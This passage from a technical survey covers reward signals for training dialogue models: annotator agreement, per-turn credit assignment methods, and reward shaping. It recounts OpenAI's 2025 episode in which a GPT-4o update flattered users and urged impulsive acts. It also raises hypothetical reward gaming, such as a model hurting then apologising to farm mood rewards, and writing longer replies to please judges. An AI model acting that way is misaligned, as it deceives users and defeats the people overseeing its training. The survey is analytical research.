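Agreement varies widely between datasets. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) introduced FED, which has ratings of three replies from each of 124 conversations. *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced USS, a much larger dataset of 6,800 conversations about shopping, bookings and films. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConTurE, which has labels for every reply in 119 open-ended chats.

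| Dataset | Scale for each turn | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED | Overall quality, 1–5 | 5 | 0.82 (correlation with the mean rating) |
| USS | User's satisfaction, 1–5 | 3 | 0.57 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| ConTurE | Dislike, somewhat like or like, 0–2 | 3 | 0.31 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

These figures are not directly comparable. Kappa and alpha are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. Fleiss' kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as a full disagreement. A correlation does not change if one rater always scores one point lower than the others.

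Some of the figures are also higher than they would be with the raw ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi dropped whichever of the five ratings was furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away. The furthest rating is always at least about one standard deviation from the mean, so this rule removes a rating whenever the five are not identical. Sun and colleagues removed the results of annotators who were inconsistent with the others.

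Narrow questions can produce high agreement. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a dataset whose annotators judged only whether a reply was appropriate, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was above 0.8. But raters can also agree because they rarely use most of the scale. In USS, 83% of turn ratings were 3. A reward model trained on such data can be right most of the time by always predicting 3, but GRPO would then have no differences in reward to learn from.

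### Good turns and good conversations

Highly rated turns only partly add up to a good conversation, which matters if per-turn ratings are to guide training. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) had five workers rate three replies in each of 40 conversations about films, and then rate the whole conversation. The relevance of the replies correlated at 0.56 with the overall impression. Relevance and interest together explained 58% of the variation in that impression, while four ratings of the whole conversation, such as whether the user accepted a suggestion, explained 83%.

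The workers rated only three replies per conversation, which may have weakened the link. The same people also rated the whole conversation, which probably strengthened it. A successful suggestion in the last turn counted for more than earlier ones. Smith and colleagues describe the same tendency in psychological research, where people give extra weight to what they heard first and last. A whole-conversation rating can therefore depend more on a good ending than on the turn that made it possible.

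In the FED data, replies from Google's chatbot Meena got a higher average rating than replies from people, 4.19 compared with 3.85 out of 5. For whole conversations, people scored higher, 4.60 compared with 4.11. Meena's conversations scored lower on variety and topic depth, which a rater can hardly notice when looking at one reply at a time. Training on ratings of single replies could therefore produce a model whose replies are each interesting but whose conversations lack variety and depth.

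Users may also rate a conversation differently from outsiders. Ghazarian and colleagues had annotators mark each Alexa reply in a set of open-ended chats as appropriate or not, then averaged the marks for each conversation. The averages correlated at 0.50 with the annotators' own ratings of the conversations, but at only 0.16 with the users' own ratings. The annotators read transcripts, so they missed the tone of voice, and they could reread earlier turns that a user may have forgotten. Outsiders' ratings are closer to users' ratings on practical tasks. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) reports that experts' ratings of single Alexa responses correlated at 0.8 or more with ratings from users.

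### What disagreement does to a reward model

Developers usually average the ratings of a reply and train a reward model to predict the average. This works if raters disagree because of random errors. Let ρ be the correlation between two raters' scores. With n raters, the share of the variance in the averages that reflects what the raters have in common is

nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, close to the agreement in ConTurE, the share is 30% with one rater, 56% with three and 81% with ten. A reward model can also average out random errors over many similar replies, so low agreement mostly means the model needs more data.

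Averaging fails when people really want different things. Suppose the user has just mentioned their father's illness, and five raters score two possible replies.

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who would look after the father | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Offers general sympathy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

Three of the five raters prefer the question, but the sympathetic reply has the higher mean because nobody dislikes it. A reward model that learns these averages perfectly will score the sympathetic reply higher. If GRPO compares only these two replies, this small gap produces advantages as large as a wide gap would, and the policy learns to write replies that few people dislike, even if most would prefer something else.

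With only three raters, the label depends on who they are. Of the ten possible groups of three from these five people, four favour the question and six favour sympathy. Hiring more raters would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't help the users who agree with the minority.

Siro and colleagues found signs of such differences. Some of their workers cared mainly about whether a reply was relevant, while others were content if it was interesting. The researchers classed 8 of the 40 conversations as subjective because the workers' overall impressions differed too much.

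Reward models also learn how raters used the scale. In *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting*, Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict ratings of whole conversations for a research competition. Each conversation had a single annotator, so nobody could measure agreement. In the training data, some qualities had a scale of 0 to 100, but most scores lay between 6 and 10, presumably because some annotators thought the maximum was 10. The test data used a scale of 1 to 10 for the same qualities. The models did worse on the test data, and Elizabeth and colleagues suggest the mismatch in scales as one reason, along with overfitting.

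### Experts who shape the rubric

Experts have too little time to label thousands of turns. They can instead grade a small sample and explain their grades, and researchers can turn the explanations into a rubric that a judge can apply to every response.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried this at the investment company Vanguard. Their model rewrites a user's question as a search query. Experts looked at about 100 questions with rewritten queries and the passages each query found, and graded from 0 to 2 whether those passages answered the question. They also scored the query from 0 to 2 on four criteria, which became the rubric:

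- keeping the meaning of the question (weight 0.35)
- keeping names, dates and other key details (0.25)
- being specific (0.25)
- being a single, clean query (0.15)

A query that gets 2, 1, 1 and 2 on these criteria scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.75. The training reward combined this score with an automatic one, which was higher when the answer appeared nearer the top of the results. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 79,000 questions, with eight queries per question. The judge therefore scored more than 600,000 queries on the basis of 100 graded examples.

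| Training reward | Answer in the top three results | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original question) | 71.91% | – |
| Binary (answer found or not) | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Graded search score | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| Graded search score and rubric | 74.00% | 44.6% |

Nearly all of the extra signal came from grading the search results, but using those grades alone did no better than leaving the question unchanged. Adding the rubric raised the result by about two points, and changing its weight in the reward from 0.15 to 0.45 made little difference. Two judges not used in training also rated answers based on the resulting searches somewhat higher.

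Part of the six-point gap with the binary reward may come from resampling, because Bansal and colleagues resampled groups with identical rewards in the graded runs but not in the binary run. The two-point gain from the rubric is more trustworthy because both graded rewards used resampling.

It is less clear how much the experts contributed. The study didn't compare its rubric with one written by a language model alone, and in the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, human-written rubrics did no better than synthetic ones written with reference answers. Before using the judge, Bansal and colleagues checked that it ranked queries as the experts did, but they give no figure for the agreement. They also used general questions with known answers, although the method is meant for fields like finance where answers are hard to check. The rubric scores one query at a time, so the study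 doesn't show whether 100 graded examples would be enough for replies that depend on a long conversation.

### What users do next

Users' reactions provide information about a reply without any annotator. Ghazarian and colleagues used the emotional tone of the user's next message, which an existing program scored from −3 to 3, and whether the user ended the conversation. They trained one model on about 6,200 Alexa conversations to predict these reactions, and another on human labels for 500 conversations. They compared the predictions with human ratings of single replies in three sets of conversations.

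| Training signal | Alexa users | Paid testers | ConTurE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| Tone of the next message and leaving | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The figures are all modest correlations. Still, the free signals did better in two of the three sets, probably because there were many more of them. The average tone of users' messages also correlated at 0.38 with users' own ratings of their conversations, compared with 0.16 for annotators' marks.

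But the same reaction can have different causes. The tone scores relied partly on recordings of the user's voice. When Ghazarian and colleagues used only the text, the program treated "no" as negative even when the user was just answering a question.

Leaving is just as ambiguous, because users also leave when they have what they came for. It also misses most failures. Sun and colleagues found that when an automated shopping assistant misunderstood customers, about 64% gave more information, 17% switched to a human agent and only 10% quit.

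Users also give more information after a good question. In the job conversation, the user mentions the brother because the model asked who would look after the father. A reward that treats every clarification as a sign of failure would penalise that question. Rephrasing is a clearer sign of failure, since a user who repeats a request in other words probably didn't get what they wanted. Bodigutla and colleagues told their annotators to take rephrasing into account.

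A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is more explicit and applies to one particular response, but it doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because users press it right after reading, before they know whether the advice was any good. If the model had told the user in the first turn to trust their instincts and take the job, it might have earned a thumbs-up, even if the user regretted the decision months later.

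### The sycophancy episode at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety concern, partly because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

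The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour replies that agree with them. The company believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.58. If it makes up half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. The order changes when approval reaches about 43% of the total.

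OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed the model's training data and its memory of past conversations, and the company published no experiment separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from the rest.

The tests before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of users' positive signals, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on April 24. Three days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

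OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce the reward for flattery, but a user's satisfaction weeks later depends on many turns, and training still requires a way to identify which turns contributed to it.

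## Dividing one conversation score among its turns

A user's satisfaction weeks after a conversation and the answer to most surveys are each a single number for many turns. Getting per-turn rewards from such a number requires deciding how much of it to assign to each turn. Researchers have tried using statistical fitting, the listener's facial expressions, and language models applied to the transcript. These methods can divide the same rating very differently, and it is hard to tell which division is right because nobody observes a turn's true contribution.

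### Turn rewards that add up to the rating

Return decomposition means learning a reward for each turn so that the rewards in a conversation add up to its rating. Training adjusts a reward model r, which scores the response a_t given the history s_t, to reduce the average of

(R − Σ r(s_t, a_t))²

over many conversations, where R is the rating. The fitted rewards in the proof by Jia and colleagues have to meet the same condition.

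A single conversation leaves the division almost completely open. Suppose a user rates a three-turn conversation 6 out of 10.

| Division | Turn 1: a question | Turn 2: a generic list | Turn 3: a suggestion | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Everything to the last turn | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty for the list | 5 | −3 | 4 | 6 |

All three divisions fit the rating perfectly, but only the third discourages generic lists.

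Ratings of more conversations can determine how much each turn contributed if the same kinds of turn recur. Suppose every question adds q to the rating, every list adds l and every suggestion adds s. One conversation has one of each and is rated 6. Another has two questions and a suggestion and is rated 8, and a third has a list and two suggestions and is rated 5. Only q = 3, l = 1 and s = 2 fit all three ratings. But if every conversation had as many questions as suggestions, the ratings would determine only the sum q + s, not q and s separately.

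Real turns rarely repeat, and there are far more turns than ratings, so a reward model can give turns rewards that add up to the right totals but are of little use for training. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021) call the problem ill-posed for this reason in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*.

The method also assumes that contributions add up. That suits a running robot, where each step adds some distance. In the job conversation, the question about the father is valuable largely because later turns use the answer. A reward model that reads the whole history can account for this dependence, but it can also fit the ratings perfectly by assigning the entire rating to the last turn and 0 to every earlier turn, which is an outcome reward again.

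### Differences between successive predictions

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, call this last problem "explaining away", because later states account for the result and the earlier actions that caused it get no credit. Their method trains a network to predict the final result after every step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

r_t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

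Suppose the network predicts a rating of 5 at the start, 6 after the first turn, 4 after the second and 8 after the third. The three turns get rewards of +1, −2 and +4. If the user then gives a 9, the 1-point difference from the last prediction becomes an extra reward at the end, so the starting prediction and all the rewards add up to 9. To limit explaining away, the network's input at each step is what changed since the previous step, so a late input can't summarise everything before it.

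Moving rewards between steps leaves each trajectory's total unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy therefore stays the same even if the division is poor, so a good division only makes learning faster. The guarantee applies when training adds up all the rewards that follow a step. In the ideal division, each step's reward already includes its expected effect on the future, so training could use that reward alone.

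Predictions also change because of what the user says. In the job conversation, the user's fifth message reports that the employer will wait three months. If the network makes its predictions after each response, the news raises the prediction made after the fifth one, and that response, a paragraph of congratulations, gets the reward. Comparing several responses to the same message would remove this error, because they would all share the increase.

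The researchers tested RUDDER on 52 Atari video games by adding it to PPO. The combination learned faster than PPO alone on 32 games and more slowly on 20, and it reached higher final scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. RUDDER helped most in games with long delays. In Bowling, for example, it moved the reward from the end of the game to the actions that steered the ball. The researchers warn that the method can create spurious rewards, since any prediction error changes the reward for that step. It also had 200 million frames of play under fixed rules for each game, which is far more evidence than a set of conversation ratings contains.

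### Random samples and the pull towards equal shares

Fitting turn rewards to a total requires the reward model to process every step of a trajectory, which is expensive for long ones. Ren and colleagues instead pick K of the T steps at random, add up their rewards and multiply the sum by T/K to estimate the total. The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the steps picked, and squaring the error turns this variation into a penalty. For each trajectory the penalty is

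T² × (variance of the step rewards) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

One division in the table is 5, −3 and 4, which gives a true total of 6. With K = 1, the estimated total is 15, −9 or 12, depending on the turn picked, and the average squared error is 114. This error falls to 28.5 with K = 2 and to 0 with K = 3. With equal shares of 2, the estimate is always 6, so the error is 0.

Among divisions that fit equally well, this method therefore selects the most even one. With K = 1, it amounts to sharing each rating equally among the steps and averaging the shares wherever the same step recurs. The penalty was crucial to good performance in the researchers' experiments with simulated robots. But how even a division is has nothing to do with which turn helped, and assuming an even split is particularly doubtful for conversations, where one careless sentence can outweigh ten good ones.

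### The listener's face as a guide

Some recordings contain evidence about individual turns as well as a final rating. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people. The conversations average 31 minutes and 159 turns, for a total of roughly 264,000 turns. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

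The GELI method trains a reward model toward two goals. The rewards for the turns in a conversation should add up to the conversation's rating, and the reward for each turn should be close to 1 if the listener's face looked positive in response and close to 0 otherwise. The reward model takes only text as input, so it can later score a chatbot's replies without a camera.

The table compares reward models on both goals. The last column gives the average reward for turns that got a positive facial reaction minus the average for other turns.

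| Reward model | Squared error in the total | Difference by facial reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average rating | 245 | 0 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| Randomised decomposition | 172 | 0.007 |
| Facial reactions only | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| GELI (both goals) | 177 | 0.063 |

RUDDER predicted the totals worse than guessing the average. Randomised decomposition did better, but it gave nearly every turn the same reward, which its penalty encourages. GELI fitted the totals almost as well, and its rewards varied about three times as much.

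Lee and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with each kind of reward. Crowd workers read conversation histories with replies from the different models and marked which replies met various criteria.

| Source of the reply | Positive | Interesting | Would talk to again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | 26.7% | 24.3% | 28.0% |
| Randomised decomposition | 16.3% | 18.0% | 11.3% |
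| Facial reactions only | 25.3% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GELI | 44.3% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| The person in the recording | 16.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Training on a conversation's rating divided among its turns, without further evidence, made the model worse than no training at all. Training on facial reactions alone didn't help either. Combining the two did clearly better, although each model was trained only once.

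The real speakers in the last row scored below the untrained model, but this result calls for some caution. They probably scored low because transcribed speech, with its "uh huh" and "yeah", reads poorly. The crowd workers judged how a reply reads, while the CANDOR ratings measured how a listener felt.

### A language model that divides the rating

GELI needs a hand-written rule that turns a facial expression into a number. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) introduces LLM-GELI, which replaces this rule with OpenAI's language model o3-mini. The model receives the transcript and the listener's rating of the conversation, and distributes that rating over the other speaker's turns. The scores can be positive, negative or zero, but must add up to the rating. In a second version, the prompt also describes the listener's reactions in words, including pitch, loudness, gaze, nods,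 smiles and facial emotion.

The reactions can change a turn's score substantially. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The version that uses only the transcript scores the question as neutral or slightly positive, presumably because asking shows interest. The version with reactions scores it as clearly negative, perhaps because the listener looked or sounded uncomfortable.

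The researchers then distilled these scores into a smaller reward model by training it to reproduce them. This model reads only the text, so it learns that a question about college was bad, but not that the low score came from the listener's facial expression. If the next user is happy to talk about college, the model may penalise a good question.

With o3-mini's scores, the squared error in the total fell to about 25, compared with 172 for randomised decomposition. This low error is weak evidence for the division, since o3-mini was given the rating and told to match it. The comparison with facial reactions is more informative. The difference was −0.001 for the transcript-only version and 0.012 for the version with reactions, both well below GELI's 0.063. When Lee and colleagues asked people to judge from the text alone how each turn would make the listener feel, the difference was 0.087.

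The researchers trained Llama 2 with these rewards and again had crowd workers judge replies to CANDOR conversations.

| Training reward | Positive | Interesting | Would talk to again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| Randomised decomposition | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| GELI | 25.7% | 19.3% | 23.3% |
| LLM-GELI, transcript only | 25.3% | 18.0% | 20.0% |
| LLM-GELI with reactions | 23.3% | 21.7% | 21.3% |

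Both versions improved on the untrained model and did about as well as GELI, so their main benefit is that nobody has to design the rule by hand. On a separate set of emotional-support conversations, the version with reactions increased the share of replies that left workers willing to talk to the model again from 17.1% to 39.9%, but reduced the share they considered sensible from 92.0% to 77.0%. According to the paper, small changes to the prompt can also change the turn scores considerably.

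### Learning the division from outcomes

A reward model can also learn which turns matter from the outcomes of many conversations, without facial reactions or a judge. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, do this with a method called ITPO. They start with two copies of the language model, keep one fixed as a reference and train the other. A response's score is

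score = β × log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference)

where β is a constant. The scores of all turns are added up and converted into a predicted chance of success, and training brings this prediction closer to the actual outcome. The trained copy therefore comes to favour responses that are more common in successful conversations than in failed ones.

Only the sum of the scores affects training, so the conversation's outcome doesn't determine how to divide the score among turns, just as in return decomposition. The method relies on the language model to generalise across similar turns. In the experiments, the ranking of turns settled quickly, while scores for single tokens kept fluctuating.

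The size of the scores also drifts during training. A second version, Norm-ITPO, therefore uses them only to divide the actual outcome R:

reward for turn k = R × exp(score_k / η) / Σ exp(score_j / η)

With η = 1, scores of 2, 0 and 1 produce shares of about 67%, 9% and 24%. If the outcome is 0.8, the rewards are 0.53, 0.07 and 0.20. A very small η gives almost all the reward to the highest-scoring turn, and a very large one gives nearly equal shares. No turn can get a negative reward, so a turn that invents a law still earns a little credit if the conversation succeeds. One excellent turn also reduces the shares of all the others, even the good ones.

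Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model in conversations with a simulated user. The model had to tutor a student in maths, write a document the user had in mind, or diagnose a patient and recommend treatment. The table shows results with GRPO. The scores combine success at the task with a deduction for long outputs.

| How turns were rewarded | Maths tutoring | Document writing | Medical advice |
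|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome for every turn | 21.4 | 37.3 | 61.7 |
| Random shares | 20.7 | 36.0 | 58.6 |
| Shares chosen by a judge | 22.6 | 37.2 | 60.6 |
| ITPO | 23.5 | 39.9 | 63.1 |
| Norm-ITPO | 26.8 | 37.9 | 68.7 |

The random shares serve as a control because they give turns different rewards without any information about quality. They did slightly worse than not dividing the score at all, so ITPO's gains must come from the information in its scores and not merely from varying the reward.

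Part of the gain in maths tutoring comes from shorter outputs. ITPO got 26.4% of problems right, the same as the undivided outcome, but used 40% fewer tokens. Norm-ITPO got 31.1% right, only slightly more than the judge's 30.6%, with about half as many tokens. The researchers chose a fairly small judge, with 14 billion parameters, because a larger one would have been too slow and expensive during training.

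### Sotopia-RL: scoring turns in hindsight

*SOTOPIA-RL*, the study of simulated negotiations and other social situations, does not require the turn rewards to add up to anything. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o play both sides in 100 scenarios. An evaluator gave each speaker a goal score G for the whole conversation. GPT-4o then read the complete conversation and rated how much each of the speaker's turns had contributed, from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a major effect). Converted to a value between 0 and 1, this rating is the turn's attribution, and the turn's reward is

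r_t = G × attribution

If G is 9 and three turns have attributions of 1, 0 and 2/3, their rewards are 9, 0 and 6, which add up to 15. A strong turn in a failed conversation still gets some reward, but less than it would in a successful one.

GPT-4o can't use the end of a conversation to score a reply the policy has just written, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict the hindsight rewards from the history and the new reply. A sensible request may succeed in one conversation and fail in another, so the reward model learns roughly how well such requests turn out on average. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using the reward model's scores to compare 16 replies to the same history.

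The table compares results on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios, for different ways of dividing the score. The starting model had learned to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, and GPT-4o gave the goal scores, which run from 0 to 10.

| Division | Rewards in the example | Goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | – | 6.76 |
| Uniform | Equal | 5.61 |
| Single turn | 9, 0, 0 | 6.64 |
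| Proportional (adds up to G) | 5.4, 0, 3.6 | 6.74 |
| Independent | 9, 0, 6 | 7.21 |

Only the independent division improved on the starting model, and uniform rewards made it much worse. Yu and colleagues think that independent scores let the language model express its judgement more freely. Another likely reason is that a proportional share depends on the rest of the conversation. A good question earns half of G if there is one other equally good turn and a tenth if there are nine. The reward model has to predict that share without information about how many good turns will follow.

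The order changed in a second test, in which the starting model wrote several replies at each turn and the reward models were used only to pick the best. The proportional version scored 7.20, the single-turn version 7.07 and the independent version 6.97. Independent scores therefore had an advantage only when the policy was trained on them, and differences of a few tenths may be partly chance.

### Adding relationships and knowledge

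The full version of the method also rewards turns for maintaining the relationship and for gaining knowledge. GPT-4o attributes each of these qualities to turns in the same way as the goal. The researchers rescale the rewards for each quality to between 0 and 1 and take the average:

rescaled reward = (reward − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum need to come from many conversations. If they came from a single one, G would multiply every term and cancel out, so a failed conversation would get the same rewards as a successful one.

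The three-part reward raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. Training on the relationship alone gave 7.24, as good as training on the goal itself. This makes sense in negotiations, where people are more willing to agree with someone they like.

However, the combination was sensitive to which parts it included and how they were weighted. Doubling the weight of any one of the three parts lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, close to the result for the goal alone. Adding believability as a fourth part lowered it to 6.30, below the starting model's score. Such small changes should matter less if the benefit came simply from covering more qualities.

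The combined reward also left out secret-keeping, which is scored from −10 (worst) to 0 (no secrets revealed). On the full set of 90 scenarios, the secret-keeping score fell from −0.09 for the starting model to −0.61.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the gain came just from smoother scores by repeating the training with attributions on a 10-point scale instead of the 3-point one. The goal score was 6.44 with the 10-point scale and 6.74 with the 3-point scale, so the finer scale didn't help. Both scores are below the starting model's 6.76, so this is weak evidence about scales in general.

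### What hindsight adds

Another experiment changed only how much of the conversation GPT-4o received when it labelled the turns. One version included the whole conversation, and the other included only the history up to each turn.

| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.76 |
| Labels without hindsight | 6.69 |
| Labels with hindsight | 7.81 |

Labels made without hindsight did not improve the goal score. This is the strongest result in the study, because the difference is large and the same model made both sets of labels. It also fits the earlier point that some qualities of a turn are visible only in its effects.

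Scores given in hindsight can also reflect luck rather than the quality of the advice. GPT-4o is instructed to give low scores to turns that the other side answered negatively, so the suggestion to ask for a later start would probably have scored low if the employer had refused. The reward model can average out such luck over many similar conversations, but not in rare situations.

### Do people see the same improvement?

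Yu and colleagues conclude that their gains do not come from reward hacking, because the gains also appear with other conversation partners, other evaluators and human raters. The human ratings support only part of this conclusion. Two annotators scored each of 28 conversations per version.

| Version | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
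| Goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People confirmed the benefit of scoring turns separately. From the earlier method to the goal-only version, the human score rose by 0.39, close to the 0.37 rise in GPT-4o's score. Adding two more qualities in the full version raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 but the human score by only 0.09, which is probably indistinguishable from no change with so few conversations.

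Like GPT-4o, four other language models used as evaluators scored the full version above the goal-only one, by 0.56 to 0.90 points. But language models can share a bias, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be.

Length is one possible explanation. The average turn grew from 37 words in the starting model to 52 in the goal-only version and 77 in the full one. Yu and colleagues count this as a sign of richer conversation, but judges may also prefer longer replies. Comparing replies of equal length would help separate the two explanations. The small gain in human evaluation is consistent with the policy having partly learned to write what language models rate highly, though it doesn't prove reward hacking.

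### Plausible credit and causal credit

Researchers often check turn scores by asking whether other judges agree with them. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, four people scored the turns of 20 conversations, and the correlations between their scores and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.64 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues had three experts pick the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. ITPO matched 47 of the 64 choices and Norm-ITPO matched 48, compared with 16 expected by chance. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which had only read the conversations, matched 58.

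This agreement shows that the scores are plausible to a reader, but not that the turns caused the result. People and language models read the same transcript and may draw the same wrong conclusion. In the tenant's conversation, most readers would probably credit the polite letter, but its politeness made no difference if the tenant was willing to send almost any letter.

Zhang proves that a transcript may not even reveal whether a turn helped or hurt. The proof can be put in terms of a video call. Suppose half of all listeners are visibly upset and half are calm, but the transcript doesn't show which. The speaker comforts the upset ones and gives practical advice to the calm ones, and every conversation goes well. Two different explanations fit these transcripts equally well:

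- Comfort works for everyone, while advice works only for calm listeners. Comfort is then the better choice on average.
- Advice works for everyone, while comfort works only for upset listeners. Advice is then the better choice on average.

The transcripts and ratings are identical in both cases, so collecting more of them or using a better judge wouldn't help. Recording the listener's face would reveal who was upset, but if speakers always comfort upset listeners, the recordings still wouldn't show how those listeners would have responded to advice.

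The Shapley value, from game theory, is a principled way to share credit, but it requires the same missing information. It gives each part of a joint effort the average amount that part adds, taken over every order in which the parts could be combined. Parts that contribute equally get equal credit, and a part that adds nothing gets none. Zhang describes a method that applies the Shapley value to segments of a model's reasoning. Doing this for a six-turn conversation would require the results of 64 combinations of turns. Most of these combinations make no sense as conversations, because later turns depend on earlier ones. If the model never asks who would look after the father, the user may never mention the brother, and the later turns have nothing to respond to.

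A direct way to test a turn is to go back to the moment before it and continue the conversation many times with the original response and many times with an alternative, keeping the policy, the kind of user and the scoring the same. Zhang shows that the average difference in the final score is then an unbiased estimate of the turn's effect compared with that alternative. The estimate depends on which alternative is chosen, since the question about the father might be much better than another generic list but no better than a different good question.

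Unlike a real user, a simulated user can restart a conversation from a saved state. The result then applies to the simulated user, which may react differently from a person. Zhang treats scores from judges and reward models as proxies until someone has checked them against such reruns. The four conversation studies compared their turn scores with facial expressions, human opinions or training results rather than with reruns. Detecting an effect as large as the invented law's takes about 200 continuations of each response, which is practical for checking a sample of turn scores but hardly for producing all of them.

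## Rewarding the change each turn makes

Some researchers keep a running measure of the user's state, such as how upset the user is, and reward each response for the change that follows it. They therefore don't need to rerun conversations or divide a final rating among the turns. The approach builds on reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier but can go badly wrong if those rewards have the wrong form.

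### Progress bonuses and riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

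In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) simplifies the problem to a bicycle on a short line of positions. Every move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gains 2 points overall and a move back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 point. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this until it has collected far more than the 100 points for arriving.

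The same could happen in a conversation if the reward were 1 whenever the user's mood rose and 0 whenever it fell. A model could repeatedly earn the reward by making a hurtful remark and then apologising.

A program rewarded for being in a good state, rather than for moving towards one, may learn to stay there instead of pursuing the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a program rewarded for keeping a bicycle balanced. These rewards can add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal, and the program may ride in circles if turning towards the goal risks a fall. Similarly, a model that got a point for every turn in which the user was calm could score higher by prolonging the conversation and avoiding difficult subjects.

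### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which added rewards are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, the four positions before the goal can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. With no discounting, a move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back costs 2 points in total, the same as without any shaping.

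In a conversation, the potential could be the user's comfort on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose it starts at 20 and is 35, 30 and 50 after the first three responses. With γ = 1, the added rewards are 15, −5 and 20, and their sum is

(35 − 20) + (30 − 35) + (50 − 30) = 50 − 20 = 30

Each value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last remain. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. With discounting, the same cancellation over N steps gives

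F_0 + γF_1 + … + γ^(N−1)F_(N−1) = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The policy can't change its starting state, so if the final potential is always 0, shaping changes the total reward for every trajectory from that state by the same amount, −Φ(s_0). The same policies are therefore best with and without shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of added reward guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged without further knowledge of the environment.

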